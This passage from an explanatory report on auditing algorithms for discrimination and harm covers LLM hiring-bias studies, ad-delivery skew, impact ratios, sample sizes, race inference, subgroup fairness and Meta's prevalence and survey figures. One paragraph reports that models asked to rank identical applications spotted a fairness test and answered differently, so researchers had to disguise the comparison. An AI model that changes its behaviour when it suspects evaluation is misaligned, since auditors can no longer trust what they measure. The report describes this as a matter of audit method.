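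Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, answered yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

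Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably due to changes in training. The later results are solid, but the earlier generation is represented by a single model, which approved 91% of applicants and so did very little screening.

Other studies disagree about the direction of bias, or find none. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five newer models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 differences they tested between groups was larger than chance could explain, once they allowed for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

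*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' average salary estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men than for women. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They then had five models, most of them older, estimate a salary, with each model playing both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The estimates favoured men in all ten combinations of model and role.

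Gao's and Keita's studies both tested GPT-4o-mini and found opposite results. The model was 1.85 points more likely to offer women an interview, but as an ordinary recruiter it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns in a single study, in which models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An audit that measures only interview offers would miss the difference in pay.

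However, part of Keita's gap comes from wording. The men's résumés contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's contained adjectives such as "empathetic", because real references often differ in this way. The researchers therefore took 300 résumés and combined each name with each set of descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect by themselves, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

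Small choices in a test's design can affect the results as much as the applicants' names do. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards, they usually said the request was a test of fairness. The researchers got usable rankings only by using applications of varying quality to disguise the comparison of names. In those rankings, being listed first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race or sex.

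In the researchers' own study, rewording the instructions seemed to make the models biased against Black applicants. They then noticed that the Black and white names in that subset were attached to different applications. The effect disappeared when they compared Black and white names on the same applications.

For current models, the evidence points to small gaps that depend on the model and the question. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for a different model or prompt, and has to test the system it uses. There is also a legal reason to test. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

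A paired test also can't detect discrimination that works through the parts of the application it holds constant. The algorithm that passed over sick Black patients did not use race as an input, so a paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have found no discrimination.

### Who sees a job advertisement

An auditor can test an advertising platform by running two different advertisements with the same target audience and comparing who sees each one. The auditor can't present the platform with two matched viewers, because the platform chooses the viewers.

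When Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advertisement reached more men than women, they suspected that rival advertisers were paying more to reach women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this on Facebook by running identical advertisements with different budgets. Over 55% of viewers were men when budgets were very low, compared with under 45% when budgets were high. Competition for viewers can therefore skew an audience independently of the advertisement's content.

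To isolate the effect of an advertisement's content, the researchers ran advertisements at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so that changes in who was online or what rivals were bidding affected them all equally. An advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and one about cosmetics could reach an audience over 90% female.

Viewers might have caused this, if men clicked on the bodybuilding picture and Facebook responded by showing it to more men. So the researchers made the pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image. Delivery still differed, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

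Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which do. They gave Facebook a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. Facebook does report where viewers live, so the researchers could tell which list each viewer came from. They also built a list with the regions swapped, to check that the regions weren't causing any difference between the groups. About 10% of viewers were reported outside these regions and could not be classified.

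When advertisements for different jobs had the same target audience, the people who saw them were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. These are the most extreme cases from a small set, so they don't show how job advertisements are delivered in general, but they do show that an advertiser who targets everybody can still reach a segregated audience.

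Facebook could reply that it was showing the lumber jobs to people with the right experience. US law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires, and more men may have them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to answer this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but whose existing staff have different proportions of men and women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Someone who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so differences in qualifications would not justify showing the two advertisements to different people.

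On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the people shown the Domino's job than of those shown the Instacart job. On LinkedIn, there was no significant difference. The researchers ran similar pairs for software engineers and sales staff, and concluded that qualifications could not justify Facebook's skew. The LinkedIn result is limited evidence of equal treatment, because the smallest samples had about 340 showings per advertisement, too few to reliably detect a gap of much less than 11 percentage points.

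In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the housing law allowed, and agreed to change its delivery system. The new system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement so far with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow any gap. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less in 91.7% of covered housing advertisements for sex and in 81.0% for estimated race.

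Imana, Korolova and Heidemann have continued to test Meta since then. In 2024 they reported that it showed advertisements for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than advertisements for comparable public universities. The settlement did not cover education. In 2025, with Zeyu Shen, they found that the new delivery system narrowed gaps but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. This would count as a success under the settlement, because Meta is judged on how evenly it distributes the showings and not on how many people see the opportunity.

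### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Paired tests use invented applicants. For real applicants, auditors usually start with the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a company interviews 10% of its male applicants and 8% of its female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. New York City's hiring-audit law requires employers to publish their impact ratios.

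The *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978, treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants may have differed in relevant ways, or the employer may be able to show that the procedure measures something the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove fairness either. Equal selection rates are only one of several definitions of fairness, and these definitions can conflict.

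The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. In Gao's study, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of applicants with white names and 90% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.98. But it rejected about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones, so Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Only one comparison in the study implies a ratio below 0.8, with Claude 3 Haiku selecting men at about 0.79 times the rate for women.

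In small samples, the ratio of the groups' selection rates mostly reflects chance. If a fair procedure gives every applicant a 10% chance of selection, and 100 men and 100 women apply, the lower rate will be less than 0.8 times the higher one more than half the time. In very large samples, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. With 500,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 10% and 9.8% differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, but their ratio is 0.98.

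Auditors therefore need a significance test as well as the ratio. Both advertising studies used the standard one for two proportions:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two samples, *p* is the share in both combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. If *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For example, if 55% of 1,000 viewers of one advertisement are women, compared with 50% of 1,000 viewers of another, *z* is 2.24 and the difference is significant.

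### How many people a comparison needs

It is best to work out the sample size before collecting any data. The auditor chooses the smallest gap worth finding, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%) and the desired chance of detecting the gap if it exists, known as the *power* (usually 80%). For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

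The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To distinguish selection rates of 10% and 8%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps require many more people. Distinguishing 10% from 9% takes about 13,500 per group.

Few employers have 3,200 applicants of each race for one kind of job. If an audit of a smaller employer finds "no significant difference", it may have had too little data, so it should also report the smallest gap it could have detected. Pooling several years or several employers gives a larger sample, but can hide biases in opposite directions, as the 108 companies showed.

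### When nobody has recorded the group

These tests require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, and that information is often unavailable. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, even though it also forbids them to discriminate by race. In Europe, the GDPR restricts collecting such data. Wang, Yin and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that job applicants sometimes withhold it because they fear discrimination.

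US regulators have often dealt with this by guessing. *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG) estimates a person's race from their surname and address. It starts with the racial make-up of people who have the surname, according to the census, and adjusts it by how common each group is in the person's area:

P(group, given surname and area) ∝ P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group)

The symbol ∝ means the results still need to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the chance that this person is Black is 0.6/2.2, or 27%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people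 live, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near one another.

US authorities used BISG in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended with an order for the bank to pay $80 million. Republican staff in Congress called the method "junk science". That was too harsh, because the estimates are informative, but the staff were right that errors in them affect the result.

The simplest effect of errors in inferred group membership is to make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups have selection rates of 10% and 8%, and 80% of the people in each inferred group belong to it. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the first inferred group will have a selection rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 8%, or 9.6%, and the second will have a rate of 8.4%. The true gap of 2 percentage points appears as 1.2, and detecting it takes about 8,900 people per group instead of 3,200. An auditor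 who knows the error rates can correct the estimate, in this case by dividing the observed gap by 0.6.

Errors in labelling people's race are usually related to the outcome. A Black family in a mostly white suburb is more likely than other Black families to be labelled white, and probably also more likely to be well off and get the loan. The people labelled Black are then poorer on average than Black people as a whole, which makes the racial gap in loan approvals look larger than it is.

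In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found both effects in car insurance data. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, with average premiums for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. About 74% of the people it labelled Black had reported being Black, but it labelled nearly a third of all Black voters as white.

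The researchers compared premiums using regressions, which can estimate the gap between groups while holding other factors constant. Before any such adjustment, each group paid this much more per month than white voters:

| Group | Using self-reported race | Expected if errors were unrelated to price | Using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
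| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mislabelling by itself would have shrunk all three gaps. But both the errors and the premiums varied with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, so the estimated gap for Black voters was too large. It was still about 30% too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment. Xin and colleagues conclude that inferred race can hide real disparities or produce spurious ones, and that regulators should use it to decide where to look further, not as a final measurement. The premiums in their study varied only by area, age and sex, so errors linked to neighbourhoods may have affected the results more than they would if prices were set individually.

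A more cautious approach is to report *bounds*, the smallest and largest gaps that fit the available data. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from an area, and the census suggests that 950 of them are Black. Even if the lender approved all 50 of the others, it approved between 550 and 600 Black applicants, so their approval rate is between 58% and 63%. If only 500 of the applicants were Black, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Bounds are most useful where groups live apart or differ sharply in some other recorded way.

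Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (*Beyond Internal Data*, 2025) extended this idea to cases where a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations and the census links occupation with ethnicity. They listed the joint distributions of all three variables that fit both sources and calculated the impact ratio for each. In simulations, the range of these ratios always contained the true one. The middle of the range was right on average but often far off in individual cases, so an auditor should publish the whole range. The researchers tested the method only with three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially as more are added.

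Real records are better still. Auditors can ask a sample of the people affected to state their group voluntarily, though those who answer may differ from those who don't. Xin and colleagues also point to a British government proposal for trusted intermediaries, which would hold the demographic data and run the comparison without showing anyone's race to the company.

### Subgroups

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating Black women badly. Suppose a lender approves 80% of Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 60% for each race and 60% for each sex. An audit that checks race and sex separately will not detect the differences between the four groups.

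Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. The obvious remedy, checking every combination of attributes, is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A dataset of 100,000 people would have fewer than 100 people in the average combination, far short of the 3,200 needed to tell a rate of 10% from one of 8%. Even if the system were perfectly fair, testing all 1,024 combinations at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms. Setting a stricter level to avoid them raises the number of people needed per group from 3,200 to about 9,800.

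Finding a mistreated subgroup is also computationally hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues considered subgroups defined by simple rules, such as "female, over 40 and disabled", and proved that finding a mistreated one is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, that of finding a simple rule that predicts labels better than chance. For example, suppose an auditor takes everyone who deserved a loan and marks those whom the system wrongly refused. A rule that picks out a mistreated subgroup also predicts these marks better than chance, and vice versa. In arbitrary data, which may not follow any neat pattern, no known method is guaranteed to find such a rule in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows.

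Real data are rarely the worst case, and ordinary prediction methods often find patterns in them. Kearns and colleagues used this to build a practical algorithm, a game between two programs called the auditor and the learner. The auditor uses a standard method, such as linear regression, to search for the subgroup with the largest violation. The learner then trains a new model that is penalised for mistreating that subgroup. In each later round, the auditor searches again, taking into account all the models so far, and the learner responds to all the subgroups found. The final system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. The researchers proved that, if both programs can solve their part perfectly, one version of the game gets close to the best fair solution in a manageable number of rounds. They ran a simpler version in their experiments, and it worked well. It is also guaranteed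 to approach the best fair solution eventually, but the proof doesn't limit how long that takes.

Someone who only wants to test a system can use the auditor alone. Anyone can check a mistreated subgroup it finds by comparing error rates, but the search is not exhaustive, so it can miss others. The algorithm multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a gap of 10 points for 1% of people counts as 0.1 points. This avoids flagging random variation in tiny groups, but it also lets a system pass the test while treating a small minority very badly.

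A search across subgroups will nearly always turn up one that looks worst off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested models on US census data and compared pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting point and the sample of people drawn. In about 58% of these pairs, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs. To guard against this, auditors can search for subgroups in one half of the data and test what they find on the other half.

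## Estimating how common a violation is

How common a violation appears to be depends heavily on the denominator. For the same platform in the same week, one denominator can give a rate fifty times as high as another.

### Views, items, users and decisions

A small hypothetical video platform has 1,000 users, who each watch 100 videos a week. It hosts 10,000 videos, and 100 of them break a rule against showing self-harm. Those 100 videos get 300 views in a week, from 150 different people. Users also report 500 videos that week, and the moderators wrongly clear 40 of them.

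| Sampled unit | Violations | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 videos that break the rule | 10,000 videos | 1% |
| Views | 300 views of those videos | 100,000 views | 0.3% |
| Users | 150 people who saw one | 1,000 people | 15% |
| Decisions | 40 wrong rulings | 500 rulings | 8% |

All four percentages are correct. An auditor samples items by picking uploads at random, so a video that nobody watched is as likely to be picked as a popular one. An auditor samples views by picking from a log of everything the platform showed, so a video with a million views is a million times as likely to be picked as a video with one. An auditor samples users by picking people at random and checking everything they saw during a fixed period. A figure for users means little unless that period is stated, because the share of people who have seen a violation can only grow as the period gets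 longer.

Counting decisions and counting people can also give different results. Suppose a benefits agency reassesses every claimant each month and gets 1% of the decisions wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 11% of claimants will get at least one wrong decision in a year. But if the software always misreads one kind of payslip, the same 1% of claimants may get a wrong decision every month. The share of wrong decisions is 1% in both cases, so an agency that publishes only that figure leaves out how many claimants were affected and how often.

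If the norm is that children shouldn't see self-harm videos, a count of uploads is of little use, since many uploads reach nobody. The share of views that go to these videos is good for tracking how well a platform keeps them out of its feeds as a whole, but a parent probably cares more about the share of children who see one.

Outside auditors often can't sample views directly, so they recruit some users and record many views from each. Views from one person tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of views from different people. The standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of views per person and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike one person's views are. If 100 people contribute 100 views each and ρ is 0.05, the 10,000 views contain about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

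Estimating the rate of rare violations requires a large sample. If a random sample of 3,000 views contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, because at that rate about 5% of samples that size would contain none. On a platform with 10 billion views a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10 million violations a day.

### A share of videos is not a share of views

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a percentage that is easy to misinterpret. The researchers ran test accounts with teenage profiles on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and its rival Kwai. Some accounts were new, while others had first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos and followed 30 to 50 typical creators, in line with the habits reported by 683 Chinese teenagers. The researchers collected 186,727 videos over six months and report that 6.11% were potentially harmful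 and featured or targeted teenagers. More than half of these contained sexually exploitative images of children.

The 6.11% is a share of the videos collected, so a video with ten million views counts the same as one with a hundred. Suppose that 611 of 10,000 videos are harmful and that each of the others gets 2,000 views. The harmful ones account for 1.6% of all views if they average 500 views each, and 16% if they average 6,000. Zhou and colleagues found that the harmful videos got fewer likes than the others, which suggests that their share of views was lower than 6.11%, though likes are only a rough guide to views.

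The collection also wasn't a random sample of what teenagers watch. The researchers looked for videos that a teenager might come across and an adult probably wouldn't, especially harmful ones, and they used only a few accounts, which can't represent millions of teenagers. Both platforms have a "Youth Mode" that blocked every harmful video in the researchers' tests, and 30% to 41% of the surveyed teenagers used it. Average exposure to harmful videos would therefore be lower among all teenagers than among those who leave it off.

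Prevalence can also change over time. A crackdown in 2025 reportedly cut the prevalence of harmful videos by more than 75%, so an average over several months may not describe any single month well.

### Counting with an imperfect classifier

To label so many videos, the researchers used a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into violations and non-violations. A classifier's mistakes matter far more when violations are rare.

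Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts are violations, a true prevalence of 0.1%, and that the classifier has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the violations, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. It correctly flags 90 posts and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. That makes 1,089 flags, or 1.09% of all posts, which is about eleven times the true prevalence. Only about 8% of the flagged posts are violations.

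If the auditor knows both error rates, they can work backwards. With a true prevalence of π,

flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (sensitivity − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the correct rate, 0.1%.

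But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the FPR can make the estimate badly wrong. If the true FPR is 0.9% and the auditor assumes 1%, the classifier flags 0.99% of posts and the estimated prevalence is slightly below zero. If the true FPR is instead 1.1%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true prevalence. A negative estimate means that the classifier's errors are too large, or too poorly known, to measure violations this rare, so an auditor shouldn't round it up to zero and report that there are none.

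Measuring the classifier's false positive rate precisely enough, to within 0.02 percentage points, would require people to label about 950,000 harmless posts. They could instead label about 96,000 randomly chosen posts and estimate the prevalence directly, with the same margin of error and no classifier.

A better use of the classifier is to help choose which posts people label. The auditor splits the posts into flagged and unflagged and has people label a random sample of each. In the example, labelling 5,000 flagged posts would show that about 8% are violations, which means that flagged violations make up between 0.08% and 0.10% of all posts. Labelling 20,000 unflagged posts would typically turn up about two more violations, putting the total between roughly 0.08% and 0.13%. A simple random sample of 25,000 posts would give a wider range, 0.06% to 0.14%. Most of the remaining uncertainty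 comes from violations the classifier missed, and only labelling more unflagged posts would reduce it.

### What the correction does to the 6.11%

Zhou and colleagues report that their classifier had an accuracy of 94.29%, an FPR of 3.43% and a *precision* (the share of flagged videos that are really harmful) of 96.41%. These results are good, but they come from a test set in which half the videos were harmful. Precision depends on that proportion, and in the feeds, harmless videos greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

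The reported figures imply a sensitivity of 92%. If 6.11% is the share of videos that the classifier flagged, and people didn't check those flags, the corrected share of harmful videos is (6.11 − 3.43) / (92 − 3.43), or about 3%. Fewer than half of the flagged videos would then be harmful, compared with 96% in the test.

The 3% false positive rate (FPR) is also uncertain. The researchers held back a tenth of their 3,510 labelled videos for testing. About 175 of the test videos were harmless, so an FPR of 3.43% means that six were misclassified as harmful. With so few errors, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 7.3%. The corrected prevalence would be 5.3% if the FPR were 1.3%, and negative if it were 7.3%. The study is still good evidence that Douyin and Kwai recommended harmful videos to accounts with teenage profiles, but much weaker evidence of how many there were.

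### Labelling with language models

Auditors now often use a language model as the classifier, as Saffari and Pierri did to estimate harm rates on TikTok. A model that agrees with human labellers 99% of the time would be reliable for a violation that affects a quarter of all videos. But if a violation affects one view in a thousand, the 1% of mistakes could outnumber the violations ten to one.

The auditor has to have people label a random sample of the material being audited, because an error rate measured on another dataset may not apply to it. A model that rarely misjudges cooking videos, for example, may often misjudge medical ones.

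Language models are more reliable for comparing prevalence than for estimating its absolute level. The flagged share equals FPR + π × (sensitivity − FPR), so the first FPR term cancels out when the auditor subtracts one month's flagged share from another's. If the true prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the classifier in the example flags 1.18% instead of 1.09%, and dividing the difference by 0.89 (sensitivity − FPR) recovers the increase of 0.1 points. This works only if the error rates stay the same. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a change in what people post can alter them. An operator that changes models should therefore run the old and new ones on the same material for a while, so that readers don't mistake a difference between the models for a change in prevalence.

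### Meta's prevalence figures

Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to help measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, and that its next reports would reflect this change.

Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that went to content that breaks its rules, and estimates it by having reviewers label samples. For the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook, down from 0.19–0.20%. It attributed the decrease to changes in its detection technology.

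On Instagram, the estimated share of views containing nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said the increase was only apparent, because improvements to reviewers' training and workflow that quarter had affected how they labelled the samples. This is plausible, and it would mean that those improvements raised the measured prevalence by about half, even if what users saw didn't change. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were presumably too low, and anyone comparing years needs to know by how much.

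A share of views is a sensible measure, and much more informative than the removal counts that operators also publish. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025 and says it took down 92% of them before anyone reported them. The number of removals can rise because there are more scams or because Meta is better at catching them. The 92% excludes every scam ad that Meta never found, and an ad that nobody reported may still have reached thousands of people before Meta removed it.

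Meta uses an even larger denominator. It reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could mean nearly 200 million wrong removals for every 200 billion posts. Someone whose post was removed would rather know what share of removals are wrong. If Meta had removed 400 million posts in total, nearly half of those removals could have been wrong, and the published figure would still be less than 0.1%.

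### What Instagram's users reported

Meta has also surveyed users directly. Arturo Béjar, who had led the company's work on online safety, ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey between 27 June and 8 July 2021. He asked almost 240,000 Instagram users whether they had experienced any of 22 kinds of harm, including bullying, hate, misinformation and unwanted sexual advances. He asked those who said yes how often it had happened in the previous seven days and where on Instagram.

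Béjar testified to Congress about the risks to children in November 2023, and Meta disclosed the research to state attorneys general who were suing it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that counted the Grok images, also obtained a copy. CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* gives these results for users of all ages over seven days:

| Experience | Share of users |
|---|---|
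| Saw misinformation | 30.3% |
| Witnessed hate | 25.3% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% |
| Saw self-harm content | 6.7% |

Teenagers reported more harm than adults. Within a week, 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 57.3% of 16- and 17-year-olds had encountered at least one of the harms. The share was 43.5% among people between 35 and 44, and 31.2% among people of 45 or older.

The answers about location show which parts of Instagram to examine. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages. People who had seen hate mentioned the feed and stories (31%) about as often as search and the Explore page (31.3%), and they could choose more than one location. A sample of feed views would therefore miss much of the harm.

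Another result became public in February 2026, when a court released parts of a deposition by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Among users aged 13 to 15, 19% reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images in the app, and about 8% reported seeing somebody harm themselves or threaten to (Rozen, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*). The figures come from a Meta survey of users' experiences, presumably BEEF.

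### Meta's objections to self-reports

Mosseri said in the deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", and that Meta doesn't generally share their results. A Meta spokesman pointed out that the figure on nudity came from users' reports, not from a review of posts.

Some of this is right. People forget things, or remember something from last month as if it happened last week. Their ideas of what counts as hate or nudity may also be broader than Meta's rules. As with data donation, people with bad experiences may be more willing to take part. If they were one and a half times as likely to respond as everybody else, a true rate of 13.5% would show up as 19%. With almost 240,000 people in the survey, chance hardly affects the percentages, but a large sample doesn't remove any of these biases.

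None of these problems makes the survey worthless. In that example, more than one in eight young teenagers would still have seen unwanted sexual images. The biases can also make the figures too low, since a 13-year-old may not want to tell Instagram about something embarrassing. The broader definitions are partly an advantage, because a survey of unwanted experiences covers things that hurt people without breaking Meta's rules. A prevalence figure based on those rules leaves these out. Béjar told Congress that Meta's approach dealt with only "a fraction of a percent" of the harm that people experienced.

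Mosseri also said that most of the explicit images arrived in private messages, which many people don't want Meta to read. This is a serious reason for Meta not to scan messages, but it strengthens the case for surveys, because asking recipients is one of the few other ways to find out how common these images are.

### How both figures can be true

In 2021, shortly after the survey, a senior Meta executive announced that hate speech accounted for 0.05% of views on Facebook, according to CCDH. That figure is compatible with the survey's finding that a quarter of Instagram users had witnessed hate within a week, although the two seem to conflict.

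Suppose a user sees 200 items a day, or 1,400 a week, and each has a 0.05% chance of being a violation. The user can expect 0.7 violations a week. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1400 ≈ 0.50

So half of all users would meet a violation every week, although 99.95% of views were fine.

Users in the survey who had seen hate speech said they saw it 3 or 4 times in the week, on average. Since they made up 25.3% of users, the average over all users is between 0.76 and 1.01 encounters a week. Dividing by 1,400 views a week gives a prevalence of 0.05% to 0.07%, surprisingly close to the 0.05% that Meta announced. The agreement is partly luck, because the 200 items a day is an assumption, the two figures are for different apps, and users and Meta define hate differently. But it shows that the users and Meta could both be right.

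An even lower prevalence would produce the result for nudity. If each user has 1,400 views a week and exposure is spread evenly, 19% of users would see a violation in a week if only 0.015% of views, about one in 6,600, were violations.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same exposure, which is unlikely on a platform that personalises its feeds. If all the violating views went to a tenth of the users, each of them would see about seven a week. The prevalence by views would still be 0.05%, but only 10% of users would be affected instead of 50%, and much more severely. The survey result for hate lies between these extremes.

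Campaigners say that Meta uses prevalence to make harm look smaller, and CCDH calls it a way to "deny the problem and delay taking action". Meta has an incentive to publish the smaller number, but the share of users who saw a violation can mislead too, since it counts a person who glimpsed one nasty comment the same as a person who saw fifty. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many users saw no violations, one violation, and ten or more in a week, both overall and by age group. It has the logs to do this for posts. For messages, it could ask a random sample of users every quarter and publish the answers with the response rate.

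### The August 2026 settlement

Some of these measurements became public only because of lawsuits. The states' lawsuit revealed BEEF, and Mosseri's deposition came from federal litigation in California over harm to young users. The states' case went to trial in August 2026, and Meta settled in less than ten days. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta's teen social media settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The other $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. Some reports give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

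The settlement requires an independent auditor approved by both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. The auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents won't be able to use the reports to check Meta's figures.

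Compliance with some of the settlement's terms is easy to measure. Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That target covers speed, not accuracy, so the auditor would need to sample the decisions as well. A court order would also forbid Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. Scientific American reports that a new research foundation will study teenagers' well-being online, which could provide survey data that Meta doesn't control.

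Other terms will affect exposure without changing prevalence. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day on the apps unless a parent lifts the limit. If this cut a teenager's viewing from 200 items a day to 100, the chance of seeing a violation within a week would fall from 50% to about 30%, with violations still at 0.05% of views. The drop would show up in a survey like BEEF but not in Meta's published prevalence.

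### The New Mexico privacy verdict

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and sued on its own. A jury there found against Meta in a child-safety case in March 2026. The verdict that followed in September was in a separate privacy case arising from the Cambridge Analytica affair, which involved data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles.

A jury found that Meta violated New Mexico's consumer protection law more than 43 million times by making misleading public statements about how Facebook handled personal data. On 21 October, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta is appealing.

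Accounts of the verdict differ on whether the jury found that Meta had lied about harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* describes 26 deliberate lies, some about hate speech and misinformation, but Schuettler reports that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Both report that the jury found Meta had misled people about privacy.

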